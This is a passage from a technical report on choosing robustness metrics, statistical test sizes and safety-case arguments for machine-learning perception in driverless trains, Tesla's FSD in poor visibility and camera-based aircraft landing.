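This is almost 300 times better than required. Gleirscher and colleagues conclude that such a system could already be certified with cameras alone. The certification would use UL 4600, because existing railway standards don't allow for imperfect machine learning. Peleska, Brüning and colleagues (2023) develop the statistical test further in *A Stochastic Approach to Classification Error Estimates in Convolutional Neural Networks* and add an upper confidence limit. They consider driverless high-speed passenger trains infeasible today, because nobody has published reliable failure probabilities for camera-based detection above 120 km/h.

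The result is 4% raised to the sixth power. No test could confirm it directly, since that would take about 730 million demands without a miss. It holds only if six cameras looking at the same stretch of track fail independently.

### What fog does to independence

Gleirscher and colleagues recognise that fog, snow and sandstorms affect all the cameras at once. They leave these conditions out of the independence test because the cameras can detect them. In fog, for example, successive images would be identical and show no discernible shapes. At least one channel should detect this, and the train would make an emergency stop.

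That is plausible for fog so dense that the camera picks up nothing. But in fog with a visibility of 400 metres, the rails and masts near the train are still clear and move from one image to the next, so no channel would raise an alarm. A person 386 metres away keeps only 6% of their contrast, and all six channels would have difficulty detecting them.

Suppose 1% of demands occur in such fog, and each channel then misses half of all obstacles. If each channel misses 3.5% the rest of the time, its overall miss rate is still 4%, so testing channels individually would not reveal the problem. But in fog, all six miss the same obstacle in 0.5⁶, or 1.6%, of cases, even if their remaining errors are independent. The hazard rate rises to about 1.3 × 10⁻⁵ per hour, which is 38,000 times the calculated rate and 130 times the tolerable one. It would stay within the tolerable limit only if such fog accounted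 for no more than about one demand in 13,000.

Using different types of sensor helps only if the condition affects them differently. Fog impairs laser scanners as well as cameras, so the passenger train's camera and scanner might perform as follows.

| | Share of demands | Camera misses | Scanner misses | Both miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fog | 96% | 4.8% | 8.3% | 0.4% |
| Fog | 4% | 60% | 50% | 30% |
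| All demands | 100% | 7.0% | 10.0% | 1.6% |

The camera meets its threshold of 93% recall, and the scanner misses 10% of people, as assumed. Yet both miss the same person in 1.6% of cases, more than twice the 0.7% that the developer allowed. Three quarters of these joint misses occur in fog.

The developer can avoid the assumption by testing the sensors together in each relevant condition and counting the people both miss. Gleirscher and colleagues suggest adding radar and laser scanners to reduce the hazard rate further. Radar would probably help most here, because fog hardly affects it. The developer could also slow the train while visibility is still well above the level at which the cameras detect a problem.

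### How many demands a test needs

A PFD of 1% is within reach of a direct test. If a system fails on a share $p$ of demands, the chance that it passes $n$ independent demands without a miss is $(1-p)^n$. For 95% confidence that the PFD is below $p$, this chance must be at most 5%:

$$n\ge\frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)}$$

The tester needs 299 demands without a miss for a PFD of 1%, and 2,995 for a PFD of 0.1%. The confidence level describes the test, in that a system with a PFD of 1% or more would pass the 299-demand test at most one time in 20.

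The number of test demands needed to claim that a system is as good as the driver depends on the estimate of the driver's error probability. ATO-Risk's estimates for clearly recognisable obstacles range from 0.86%, which requires 346 demands, to 0.1%, which requires 2,995.

Requiring no misses in 299 trials can also reject a good system. A longer test that allows a few misses gives the same confidence and rejects fewer good systems.

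| Misses allowed | Demands needed | Chance of passing with a true PFD of 0.5% | Chance of passing with a true PFD of 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | 22% | 74% |
| 1 | 473 | 32% | 92% |
| 2 | 628 | 39% | 97% |
| 3 | 773 | 46% | 99% |

A system whose PFD is half the target is more likely to fail than pass any of these tests. The developer should therefore aim for a PFD well below the target, and has to set the number of permitted misses before testing. Repeating a failed test until it succeeds invalidates the confidence level. If ten successive versions of the software all have a PFD of exactly 1% and each takes a new test of 299 demands, the chance that at least one passes is 40%.

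Ordinary service provides far too few demands. If each train meets one dangerous obstacle a year, a fleet of 100 trains needs three years to collect 299. A condition that makes up 1% of demands needs about 29,900 ordinary demands to yield 299, and the same fleet would take 299 years. (False alarms are much easier to count. The fleet could run the 2,996 hours needed to support a limit of one in 1,000 hours within a few days, provided none occurred.)

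Testers therefore have to stage the demands. They don't need 299 demands in every condition, because a higher miss rate in a rare condition adds little to the PFD. The developer can set a limit for each condition so that the limits, each weighted by its condition's share of demands, add up to 1%.

| Condition | Share of demands | Limit on misses | Contribution to PFD | Demands needed, without a miss |
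|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 80% | 0.5% | 0.4% | 598 |
| Rain | 15% | 2% | 0.3% | 149 |
| Fog | 4% | 5% | 0.2% | 59 |
| Snow on the lens | 1% | 10% | 0.1% | 29 |
| Total | | | 1.0% | 835 |

If the system passes all 835 demands and the shares are right, the developer can be 95% confident that its PFD is below 1%. If its PFD were above 1%, the system would exceed the limit in at least one condition and have at most a 5% chance of passing the test there. A single test would take only 299 demands, but only about 12 of them would be in fog and three with snow on the lens. Detector A, which misses 10% of people in fog, would have a 28% chance of getting through 12 fog demands without a miss, compared with 0.2% for 59.

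### Why video frames are not independent demands

At ten frames per second, a camera records 299 frames in about half a minute. They may all show the same person in the same light, in which case each frame after the first adds little evidence.

A standard formula for clustered samples gives a rough idea of how little. If each approach has $m$ frames, and $\rho$ measures how similar the results within an approach are (from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical), then $N$ frames are worth

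$$\frac{N}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. With a $\rho$ of 0.9, the 7,700 frames from the earlier example are worth about 111. Even these estimate the share of missed frames and not the PFD. The number of demands in that test is 100, however fast the camera records.

Whole approaches can also depend on each other. Suppose the detector always misses a certain kind of dark coat, which 5% of people on the track wear. If the testers use one dummy in one randomly chosen outfit, there is a 95% chance that they never see the problem, whether they run 299 approaches or 3,000. With ten randomly chosen outfits, the chance is still 60%. They need 59 outfits to bring it below 5%.

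The same applies to places, postures, backgrounds and days. Running 59 approaches on one foggy morning tests one kind of fog many times. A simulator can vary all of these easily, but the demands it generates are only as varied as the people, coats and fog its programmers have modelled.

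## How the choice of metrics differs for a car and a landing aircraft

When a train's detector is unsure, the train can brake, which usually delays passengers by a few minutes. A car that brakes for no reason may be hit from behind. An aircraft on approach cannot stop, but it can climb away and try again. These differences affect all four decisions, even if the three vehicles have similar cameras and operate in similar fog.

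### Tesla's system in glare, fog and dust

The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) is investigating how Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) performs in poor visibility. FSD is a driver assistance system that steers, accelerates and brakes while a driver supervises. NHTSA opened the investigation in October 2024 after four crashes, one of which killed a pedestrian, according to *Feds Question Using Tesla FSD in Fog or Sun Glare*.

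Tesla began replacing its combination of cameras and radar with cameras alone in mid-2021. It also introduced a degradation detection system, software meant to detect when the cameras no longer work well enough and warn the driver. In March 2026, NHTSA upgraded the investigation to an engineering analysis of this software. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) summarises the evidence up to that point, which varies in strength.

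| Statement | Status |
|---|---|
| Nine crashes, one of them fatal, happened in reduced visibility with FSD in use | NHTSA's count, from crash reports and other sources |
| In the crashes reviewed, FSD did not detect the poor visibility or warn the driver until immediately before the crash | NHTSA's finding about these crashes |
| An update to the software might have affected three of the nine crashes | Tesla's own analysis |
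| A new way of processing camera data eliminates the effect of glare | Tesla's public claim. NHTSA did not know which cars had the update |
| FSD's degradation detection fails to notice poor visibility and warn drivers appropriately | The alleged defect, which NHTSA is still investigating |

In July 2026, NHTSA sent Tesla 24 detailed requests for information, with answers due by 12 August. NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) extended the deadline for eight of the answers to 23 September. After another crash in October, Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* described the investigation as still under way and put the number of vehicles at 3,203,754.

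### Missed cars and late warnings

The train has to brake by itself, so a late detection is a failure. FSD has a driver, so missing a stopped car may do no harm if the driver notices it in time. The hazardous misperception for this use case is therefore that the system misses the obstacle and also fails to warn the driver early enough.

Suppose, using invented figures, that a car travels at 108 km/h towards a stationary one. Its driver needs three seconds to look up, understand the situation and brake, and the car then brakes at 6 m/s². It covers 90 metres before braking and 75 metres while braking, so the warning has to come at least 165 metres before the obstacle. If fog limits visibility to 100 metres, neither the camera nor the driver can make out the stationary car at 165 metres. The software therefore has to respond to the fog itself, because a warning triggered when an obstacle appears,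 or when the detector loses one, would come too late.

A tester should count the demands on which both parts fail. As with the train's camera and scanner, the two failures may not be independent, because the same glare can hide the obstacle and disrupt the software meant to detect the glare. NHTSA found some evidence of this in Tesla's records, which showed further crashes in similar surroundings where the warning was late or missing. In every one of them, FSD had also lost track of the vehicle ahead or never detected it.

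NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026) asks Tesla to report three delays separately: how long the system takes to recognise an obscured view, how long it then takes to warn the driver, and how long after the warning it switches itself off. It also asks why Tesla changed one warning from red to yellow in 2024 and removed its chime. A tester who only measures when the warning appears would miss the effect of that change, because drivers may take longer to notice a silent yellow message.

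### Conditions the car cannot exclude

The letter limits the investigation to conditions that a car cannot clear, such as fog, smoke, airborne dust and glare. It leaves out ordinary rain and darkness on the grounds that wipers and headlights may deal with them. That limit is reasonable for an investigation into warnings, but a robustness test should include rain and darkness, because wipers do not dry the road and detectors trained on clear daytime scenes did worse at night than in fog.

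Rain also changes the distance at which a detection is still useful. For a car at 30 mph whose driver reacts within a second, Vassilev and colleagues calculate a stopping distance of about 26 metres on dry asphalt and 51 metres on wet asphalt. A detector that finds a stop sign 40 metres away therefore leaves the car enough room to stop on the dry road but not on the wet one, even if the rain has no effect on the image.

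A railway operator can exclude dense fog from the operational design domain (ODD), but it is less clear whether Tesla does. NHTSA quotes a post by Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, that "Tesla FSD can operate in all conditions", and asks the company whether this and similar statements are accurate. If they describe the ODD, the tester cannot leave out even the densest fog. If they don't, the car has to detect the limits of its ODD, often within seconds of driving into a dust cloud or turning towards a low sun. Degradation detection then needs its own test, which measures recall for poor visibility and counts false warnings.

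NHTSA asks Tesla for the maximum distance at which the detector itself can detect and classify objects in clear conditions, fog, smoke and glare, and for the density of the fog where Tesla knows it. Distance in metres is the right measure because the tester can compare it with the stopping distance. But as with the train, the distance up to which detection is reliable would be more useful than the maximum.

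### What crash reports reveal about exposure

The nine crashes prove that glare, fog or dust can coincide with an obstacle and a driver who doesn't react in time, and a tester can reproduce the sequence of events. But the crashes aren't enough to estimate how risky such conditions are, because nobody outside Tesla knows how far cars drive in them with FSD switched on.

Suppose FSD covered a billion miles in the period in question. If 0.1% of those miles were in poor visibility, nine crashes would mean a rate of nine per million miles driven in such conditions. If 5% were, the rate would be 0.18 per million. NHTSA has asked Tesla for monthly mileage by driving mode and vehicle model, but not by visibility, so the answer will not be enough to calculate this rate. Tesla could estimate the share of miles driven in poor visibility by checking camera images from a random sample of trips, or by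 comparing the time and place of each trip with weather records and the position of the sun.

The number of crashes is uncertain too. According to NHTSA, limits in Tesla's data and labelling prevented a uniform search for crashes and may have led to under-reporting. NHTSA does avoid one source of undercounting by including crashes in which FSD was on at any time in the 15 seconds before impact, so a crash still counts if the system switched itself off one second before it.

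Crash reports also can't provide the detector's miss rate. A crash happens only if the detector misses the obstacle, no warning comes in time and the driver fails to step in, so the reports leave out every miss that an attentive driver corrected. The number of crashes could rise without any change in the detector if drivers came to trust it more.

Outside researchers know even less. *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) questions how much the public can learn from such heavily redacted federal crash records. According to *Tesla confirma que Autopilot estaba activado en dos choques fatales* (OhMyGeek!, 2026), the published reports on earlier crashes withheld the account of what happened, the software version and whether the road was within the system's approved area of operation. Without that last detail, researchers cannot tell whether the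 system failed within its ODD or was operating outside it.

A developer choosing between two detectors should therefore use crash reports to decide what to test and driving records to set the weights. If the share of miles driven in poor visibility remains uncertain, the developer should compare the detectors over a range of weights, as for snow on the train's lens.

### The cost of braking for nothing

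In February 2022, NHTSA opened a separate investigation into what drivers call phantom braking, in which Teslas brake with no obstacle ahead. NHTSA's *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2026) lists about 25,900 affected vehicles out of 695,000. They typically lost 10 to 20 mph within one to three seconds, often in sunshine with shadows on the road. NHTSA identified no collisions and closed the investigation in June 2026, citing a low demonstrated hazard, but said that the closure did not rule out a defect.

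A short calculation helps to explain why so many incidents led to no collisions. If the driver behind copies the braking $\tau$ seconds later, the gap between the cars shrinks by

$$\Delta v\times\tau$$

where $\Delta v$ is the speed that the first car loses. With a loss of 20 mph (8.9 m/s) and a reaction time of 1.5 seconds, the gap shrinks by 13 metres. At 108 km/h, a driver who follows one second behind has 30 metres and avoids a collision. If the first car brakes to a standstill, the gap would have to shrink by 45 metres, so the second car hits it unless its driver brakes harder or swerves.

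A car that stops in a motorway lane can be dangerous. In two fatal crashes in October 2025, in Florida and Arizona, other vehicles ran into Teslas that had stopped in a lane, and Tesla confirmed in its reports that driver assistance was on. Phantom braking is one possible reason the cars stopped. OhMyGeek! mentions a medical emergency or a sleeping driver as others, and Popa (2026), in *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes*, reports that Tesla redacted the reasons.

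On a main line, the signalling system keeps the next train far enough back to stop, so the developer can count false alarms per hour and treat them mainly as delays. For a car, the number of false alarms matters less than how much each one slows the car. The false speed reduction (FSR) measures this, and multiplying it by the reaction time of the driver behind gives the distance lost between the two cars. The tester should look at the largest values as well as the total, because a single stop from 100 km/h can kill someone, while ten slowdowns of 10 km/h add up to the same total but are only a nuisance.

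The harm a false alarm can do also depends on the traffic. Suppose missing a stationary car causes a crash in half of all cases, and a false emergency stop causes a crash in one in 50 cases in dense traffic but only one in 5,000 on an empty road. If the crashes are equally harmful, a miss is as bad as 25 false stops in dense traffic and 2,500 on the empty road. Under the rule that Taylor and colleagues propose, the car should brake if the probability of a real obstacle is at least 3.8% in dense traffic, or 0.04% on the empty road.

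Reducing false alarms can increase misses, especially in fog, where real obstacles also produce weak signals. NHTSA therefore asks Tesla which updates reduced false braking in poor visibility, and whether they changed the number of missed obstacles. A developer should report both false alarms and misses for every change to the detection threshold.

### Guidance for a runway detector

On a landing aircraft, a camera could detect the runway and give the autopilot or the pilots the aircraft's position relative to it. This differs from obstacle detection because the runway is almost always there, so the task is to locate it precisely.

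Research on testing such systems is less advanced than for trains. Peleska and colleagues, working in a project led by Airbus, wanted to apply their statistical test to automatic taxiing, take-off and landing. In 2023 they still had too little data and no adequate specification for these tasks, so they used freight trains as their example. Airbus had already demonstrated automatic landings with cameras in 2020, in six test flights with five landings each. Even if all 30 landings were flawless, they would show with 95% confidence only that fewer than about one in ten fails.

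The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published the second issue of its concept paper, *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 Machine Learning Applications*, in March 2024. Levels 1 and 2 cover AI that assists people or works with them in a team, so a system that lands an aircraft without human oversight is outside the paper's scope. The paper distinguishes between the operational domain of the system and the ODD of its machine-learning component. For a runway detector, the ODD would include the distance and angle of the approach, the light, the weather and the types of runway. The developer has to show that the training and test data cover this ODD.

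EASA also separates two properties that many papers call robustness. A model is stable if a small change in the input causes only a small change in the output:

$$\lVert x'-x\rVert<\delta\ \Rightarrow\ \lVert f(x')-f(x)\rVert<\varepsilon$$

The developer has to verify stability throughout the ODD, and robustness in adverse conditions. A small change in the output is hard to define for an obstacle detector that outputs only yes or no. For a runway detector, $\varepsilon$ can be a distance in metres, so the requirement is much easier to connect to a hazard. As with the train, a stable detector can still be wrong, for example if it always places the runway 15 metres too far left.

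EASA funded a research project called MLEAP (Machine Learning Application Approval) to find methods for such checks. Its final report, also from 2024, covers whether data are complete and representative, how well models generalise, and how robust they are. In November 2025, EASA published its first regulatory proposal on trustworthy AI, NPA 2025-07, which would turn much of the guidance into formal specifications. The concept paper sets objectives and leaves the developer to choose metrics and thresholds that fit the system, so the choice again has to come from the hazard analysis.

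### Why position error matters more than missed detections

If the camera doesn't find the runway, the crew or the autopilot can go around, which means breaking off the landing, climbing and making another approach. This uses extra time and fuel. If the system reports the runway in the wrong place and nobody notices, the aircraft may land beside it or short of it.

Suppose an aircraft descends at an angle of 3 degrees towards a runway 45 metres wide and should cross its near end, the threshold, at a height of 15 metres. The crew has to decide by a height of 60 metres whether to land, which is 860 metres before the threshold. In the camera image, an object one metre wide covers two pixels at a distance of one kilometre. The system takes the aircraft's heading from other instruments and its sideways position from where the runway appears in the image. (These figures are invented, though typical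 of an airliner's approach.)

| Distance to the threshold | Width of the runway in the image | Sideways error if the runway is one pixel off | Sideways error that an IoU of 0.5 allows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 m | 18 pixels | 2.5 m | 15 m |
| 2,000 m | 45 pixels | 1.0 m | 15 m |
| 860 m | 105 pixels | 0.4 m | 15 m |

The last column is the same at every distance because a box of the right size still reaches an intersection over union (IoU) of 0.5 when it is shifted sideways by a third of its width, which for the runway is 15 metres.

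The aircraft has more than a minute to correct an error of 15 metres when it is five kilometres from the runway, but about 12 seconds at 860 metres. If it lands with this error and its outer wheels are 4 metres from its centre, the wheels on one side touch down 3.5 metres from the edge of the runway. A detector with a recall of 100% at an IoU of 0.5 could make this error on every approach.

Landing is even more sensitive to errors in height. On a 3-degree approach, each metre of height error moves the touchdown point 19 metres along the runway. An aircraft 15 metres below its estimated height would touch down at the threshold instead of nearly 300 metres beyond it.

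The most useful metric is therefore the sideways and vertical position error at stated distances, measured separately for each condition. The tester should report how often the error exceeds a limit, not just its average. Whether the error persists also matters. Software can average out an error that is 4 metres to the left in one frame and 4 metres to the right in the next, but not a constant error of 4 metres.

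The list of disturbances is different for the aircraft. If a knock turns the camera by 0.6 degrees, the runway appears 9 metres out of place at the decision point in every frame, so a misaligned camera deserves as much attention as fog. Sensor noise matters less, unless it prevents detection. A crosswind also belongs on the list because the aircraft then points slightly into the wind, which moves the runway towards the side of the image, where the lens may distort it more. Low sun is easier to predict than on a road because each runway has a fixed direction.

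*Verification for Object Detection* (2024), by Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues, studies robustness for this use case. Most tests sample altered images, but this study calculates a lower bound on the IoU for every image within a permitted range of change, such as a range of brightness. It does this by passing intervals of pixel values through the network instead of single values. If the bound is above the required IoU, no change within the range can lower the IoU below the requirement.

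Such a guarantee is stronger than any result from samples, but it only covers the images the researchers checked and the changes they described mathematically. It also has the weakness of IoU, because a guaranteed IoU of 0.5 still permits an error of 15 metres with the runway above. Keeping a purely sideways error to at most 2 metres would require an IoU of about 0.91. Calculating the bound for the position itself would be simpler.

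Realistic images are also hard to get. LARD, a public collection that Ducoffe and colleagues published in 2023, contains mostly synthetic runway images from Google Earth, with some real landing footage. The software that generates the images also marks the runway's corners, so a tester can measure position errors as well as missed runways. But Google Earth usually shows airports in clear daylight, so the tester would have to add fog, rain or glare.

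### What a go-around changes

Because a missed runway leads to a go-around, the developer can make the system more cautious. Suppose one version reports no position on 2 of every 1,000 approaches, and a wrong position that goes unnoticed on 5 of every 100,000. A second version rejects doubtful images, so it reports no position on 10 of every 1,000 approaches, but its unnoticed errors fall to 1 in 100,000. The first version has higher recall, but the second is probably safer, even though its camera would cause five times as many go-arounds.

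Go-arounds carry risk. They are demanding close to the ground, and an aircraft short of fuel cannot keep repeating them. If fog covers every airport within reach, a go-around only postpones the problem. A miss also becomes more serious as the aircraft descends. Losing the runway at 5 kilometres hardly matters if the camera finds it again, but losing it just before touchdown leaves very little time to react. A single recall figure for the whole approach would not show this difference.

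A go-around also helps only if somebody realises it is needed. In July 2017, an Air Canada crew approaching San Francisco at night mistook a taxiway for the runway and flew low over waiting aircraft before climbing away. A camera system could make the same mistake with high confidence. The tester should count detecting the wrong strip as a very large position error, not as a missed runway plus a false alarm.

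The weights are easier to find for a landing aircraft than for a car. Every flight normally ends in an approach, so the system is needed often, and airports record visibility at least hourly. An airline can therefore work out what share of its approaches takes place in each condition. Showing that the system meets its safety target is much harder. For large aeroplanes, EASA expects a catastrophic failure no more than about once in a billion flight hours, and confirming this directly would take about three billion hours without such a failure. A robustness test can therefore provide only part of the evidence, and the rest has to come from independent checks, such as comparing the camera's position with satellite navigation and a radio altimeter.

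### The three use cases compared

| Metric | Train | Car | Landing aircraft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall in each condition | Keep, over whole approaches, because a miss can kill someone | Keep, together with late warnings, because the driver may still react | Keep for predicting go-arounds, since a miss is usually safe before the decision point |
| Distance up to which detection is reliable | Keep, for comparison with the braking distance | Keep, with separate stopping distances for dry and wet roads | Keep as a secondary metric, because the camera has to find the runway before the decision point |
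| Time between warning and danger | Drop, because the train brakes by itself | Keep, because the driver needs time to take over | Keep, because the crew or autopilot needs time to go around |
| Position error at a given distance | Keep only for deciding whether a person is on the train's own track | Keep for deciding whether an obstacle is in the car's lane | Keep as the main metric, because an unnoticed error can cause a crash |
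| Recall at an IoU of 0.5 | Drop as a strict requirement, because a badly fitting box can still justify braking | Drop as the main metric, because it ignores distance and speed | Drop, because it allows a sideways error of 15 metres |
| False alarms | Keep as a count per hour, because most cause only delays | Replace the count with speed lost per event, because another car may be close behind | Replace with position error, because a false runway can attract the aircraft |
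| Worst result over conditions | Keep for deciding when to slow down or stop service | Keep for deciding when the driver has to take over | Keep for setting the weather limits for an approach |
| Failure rate weighted by demands | Keep, with staged demands, because real ones are rare | Keep, with a range of weights until the mileage in poor visibility is known | Keep, but add independent checks, because the target is too strict for a test |
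| Smallest adversarial perturbation | Drop if the depot is secure and a second sensor checks the track | Keep, because anyone can reach signs and parked vehicles | Drop for painted patterns if the airport controls access to the runway |
| Mean performance under corruption (mPC) | Drop for the final choice, because it gives rare fog too much weight | Drop for the final choice, because it ignores whether a warning came in time | Drop for the final choice, because detection scores can hide position errors |

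## Recording the selection in an assurance argument

The assurance case should record why a developer chose a particular metric and threshold for fog, because an assessor or accident investigator may ask years later. Schnitzer and colleagues quote the international standard ISO/IEC/IEEE 15026-1, which defines an assurance case as a "reasoned, auditable artefact" that supports a claim with arguments, evidence and explicit assumptions. An assurance case about safety is called a safety case.

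### An argument about fog

A claim is a statement that is either true or false, such as "the system misses at most 5% of the people on the track in fog". Evidence is something an assessor can inspect, such as a test report. The argument is the reasoning that connects the evidence to the claim, and an assumption is something the argument relies on without proof. For example, using a test in fog near Berlin to support a claim about a railway line in the Alps relies on the assumption that the fog is similar in both places.

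Goal Structuring Notation (GSN) represents such arguments as a tree, with a different shape for each kind of element. Part of the tree for the invented train could look like this.

| Element | Shape | Content |
|---|---|---|
| Goal (a claim) | Rectangle | In fog, the train fails to brake in time for at most 5% of the people on the track |
| Context | Rectangle with rounded ends | The train runs at 100 km/h only if visibility is at least 400 metres |
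| Strategy (how the argument proceeds) | Parallelogram | Consider fog in which the train runs at full speed separately from denser fog |
| Goal | Rectangle | At full speed, the system reports at least 95% of people before the braking point |
| Solution (evidence) | Circle | Report on 59 staged approaches in fog without a miss |
| Assumption | Oval marked "A" | The fog on the test days was typical of the line |
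| Justification | Oval marked "J" | If 4% of demands occur in fog, a limit of 5% adds 0.2 percentage points to the probability of failure on demand (PFD) |
| Goal | Rectangle with a diamond below it | The train slows down in time when visibility drops below 400 metres |

Solid arrows lead from each goal down to whatever supports it, and hollow arrows lead to the context, assumptions and justifications. The diamond marks a goal that nobody has supported yet. In a written report, readers could easily overlook that the developer has tested the detector in fog but has not tested whether the train can detect when the fog is too dense.

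The tree also shows that the justification leaves no margin for error in the exposure estimate. The limits for clear weather, rain, fog and snow on the lens add up to exactly 1%, the whole target. If 5% of demands occur in fog instead of 4%, and correspondingly fewer occur in clear weather, the total rises to 1.05% and the argument fails.

### The four steps of the Landscape method

GSN doesn't tell the developer which claims to make. The Landscape of AI Safety Concerns, which Schnitzer and colleagues developed in safe.trAIn, is a method for finding them. An AI safety concern is a problem specific to AI that may make a system less safe, such as inaccurate labels in the training data or a lack of robustness. The developer has to show that each concern is absent or under control, in four steps:

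1. List the concerns that apply to the use case. Published lists are a starting point, and a team of AI experts, railway experts and safety engineers removes irrelevant concerns and adds new ones. The safe.trAIn partners arrived at 22.
2. Break each concern down into goals that are specific enough to measure.
3. Write at least one verifiable requirement for each goal, which the evidence either meets or doesn't meet.
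4. Apply metrics and countermeasures throughout development and operation. If the system doesn't meet a requirement, improve it and measure again.

Some requirements cannot be measured numerically. For the concern "poor model design choices", Schnitzer and colleagues suggest requiring that at least *n* independent experts approve the reasons for the design, with *n* depending on how critical the application is.

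The developer can record the results in a table or draw them as a GSN tree. The table has a row for each combination of concern, life-cycle stage, requirement, metric and component. Meller and colleagues recommend the tree for a quick overview and the table for detailed audits.

### The robustness branch

For the component that marks the track, Schnitzer and colleagues break "lack of robustness" down into three goals, each with one requirement.

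| Goal | Verifiable requirement | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| G3.1: One can argue that robustness against adversarial attacks is not relevant | VR3.1: A team with expertise in safety, AI and railways approves the argument | The written argument |
| G3.2: The track detector is sufficiently robust in the adverse conditions specified in the operational design domain (ODD) | VR3.2: $PI(D_i)\ge v_i$ for every condition $i$ | Tests on images with simulated disturbances |
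| G3.3: A search has found no unknown weaknesses | VR3.3: $PI(D_{cf})\ge v_{cf}$ | Tests on images from the counterfactual analysis |

$PI$ is the performance indicator, here the mean intersection over union (IoU). $D_i$ is a set of test images for condition $i$, such as adverse lighting, and $v_i$ is the threshold for that condition. $D_{cf}$ contains the images from the search for unknown conditions, and $v_{cf}$ is the threshold for that set. The team has to set every threshold before the test.

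G3.1 is the weakest of the three goals because of its wording. A team can nearly always argue that something is irrelevant, and VR3.1 only requires other experts to agree. A better goal would be a claim about the railway that could turn out to be false, such as "nobody can reach the camera window unobserved". An assessor could check that claim, and the operator could notice if it stopped being true.

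VR3.2 sets a separate threshold for each condition, and the detector must meet them all. Schnitzer and colleagues say each threshold should reflect the condition's likelihood and severity, but they give no formula and leave the choice of thresholds to further research. For a person detector, the limits that together give the 1% target already reflect likelihood, since they allow 5% misses in fog but only 0.5% in clear weather. The developer can include severity by dividing a limit by the relative harm of a miss. If a miss in fog did twice as much harm as a miss in other weather, the limit for fog would be 2.5%.

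This calculation doesn't work for the track detector, because no formula converts a mean IoU of, say, 0.9 into a number of missed people. Schnitzer and colleagues warn that fixed thresholds for a single component can create false confidence, and want experts to discuss and document whether the evidence is adequate. The experts would have more evidence if the developer first shifted or shortened the marked track in simulation and counted how many people then fell outside the danger zone. Without such a test, a threshold of 0.9 would be little more than a guess, even if several experts approved it.

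Under VR3.3, if the search collects only images on which the detector fails, performance on them is zero by definition. If the developer then trains the detector on these images, a good result may only mean that it has memorised them. The developer should therefore train the detector on some of the images and test it on others that expose the same weakness. Even then, a pass shows only that the developer has fixed the weaknesses the search found, while G3.3 claims that there are no others. A developer who hardly searches could meet VR3.3 easily, so the requirement should also specify how long to search and by what method.

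Schnitzer and colleagues acknowledge that breaking a broad concern into smaller goals can leave part of it out. They also point out that addressing every concern doesn't produce an estimate of how likely the system is to cause harm, which the ISCaP template is meant to supply. A developer can therefore use the Landscape to show that they have considered robustness thoroughly, but the 1% target needs its own branch of the safety case.

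### What safe.trAIn could not show

Weiß, Drabek and colleagues describe in *Nachweis der Vertrauenswürdigkeit von KI-Methoden für den autonomen Schienenverkehr* how the safe.trAIn partners drew GSN trees for two components, the track detector and a component that combines data from several sensors, and assigned metrics to the goals as evidence. For the whole system, the partners followed the EN 50129 structure for railway safety cases and added sections on AI. Meller and colleagues report that such a case has to allow for more uncertainty than usual and rely on relative rather than absolute evidence.

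Zeller and Schnitzer consider one of the 22 concerns irrelevant and name methods or documents that can address 17 others. For the remaining four, the project could not demonstrate that the problem was under control.

| Concern | What was missing |
|---|---|
| Problems with synthetic data | Proof that results on synthetic images carry over to real ones. Zeller and Schnitzer know of no publication that provides it |
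| Unreliability in corner cases | A method for finding the corner cases of an ODD, and a reliable way to detect unfamiliar situations in operation |
| Uncertainty | The project did not address this |
| Data drift | Monitoring that detects in real time when performance drops or conditions change. Methods exist, but the project did not apply them to the train |

The gap in synthetic data also weakens the evidence for robustness. Zeller and Schnitzer count lack of robustness among the concerns that existing tests can address, but the tests under VR3.2 use simulated disturbances. If nobody can show that simulated fog represents real fog, a good result under VR3.2 shows robustness only in simulation. In a GSN tree, the developer should attach the assumption that simulated disturbances represent real ones directly to the robustness evidence, not only to a separate branch about data.

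The partners made some progress on corner cases. Weiß and colleagues describe a method for finding groups of people that a detector often misses. It cuts each person out of the test images and uses CLIP, a model that matches images with sentences, to estimate attributes such as age, gender and clothing. An algorithm then searches for combinations of up to four attributes for which the detector performs much worse than average. On RailSem19, a public collection of railway scenes, the method identified the five weakest groups for one of the project's person detectors.

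The method depends on CLIP's estimates. CLIP did fairly well on age and gender but had difficulty with accessories, posture and details of clothing. This is a problem for a railway, where posture and clothing probably matter more than age. The developer most needs to find the case of someone lying between the rails in a dark coat. The method also can't find a weakness for people who don't appear in the test images.

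For unfamiliar objects, the researchers developed PROWL, a detector that needs only 5 to 10 example images of each kind of object that the ODD allows. It compares each part of a new image with these examples and marks anything that resembles none of them closely enough. On images from a test site in Berlin, it marked a person, a car and a shopping trolley on or near the track, but also a small signal between two tracks. Marking the signal was correct because it was not on the list of expected objects, but a train that braked for everything marked would stop unnecessarily for railway infrastructure. Weiß and colleagues add that the dummies at the site often didn't match examples taken from real images. PROWL may therefore have marked a dummy as unfamiliar because it looked like a dummy, so the result is weak evidence of how PROWL would treat a real person.

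The TÜV organisations, which inspect and certify technical systems in Germany, assessed the project's concept for a safety case. They found the general approach plausible and comprehensible, with a reservation because the system was only a prototype. Their assessment concerns the method of proof, and nobody has yet approved a train on this basis.

### The SMIRK safety case

The safe.trAIn partners based part of their development process on AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems), a method from the University of York. AMLAS covers a machine-learning component from its safety requirements through data, training and testing to deployment, with a GSN pattern for the developer to fill in at each stage. It isn't based on particular weaknesses of AI, so the developer has to decide whether fog or synthetic data, for example, needs its own goal. The Landscape starts from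 a list of such weaknesses, so the two methods work well together.

The best-known published application of AMLAS is to SMIRK, a pedestrian emergency braking system that runs in a driving simulator. In *Ergo, SMIRK is safe* (2023), Markus Borg and colleagues present a safety case for its machine-learning component. They kept the ODD very small to make a complete case possible. Even so, Zeller and Schnitzer call the resulting argument huge and find it unclear whether the argument is complete and detailed enough.

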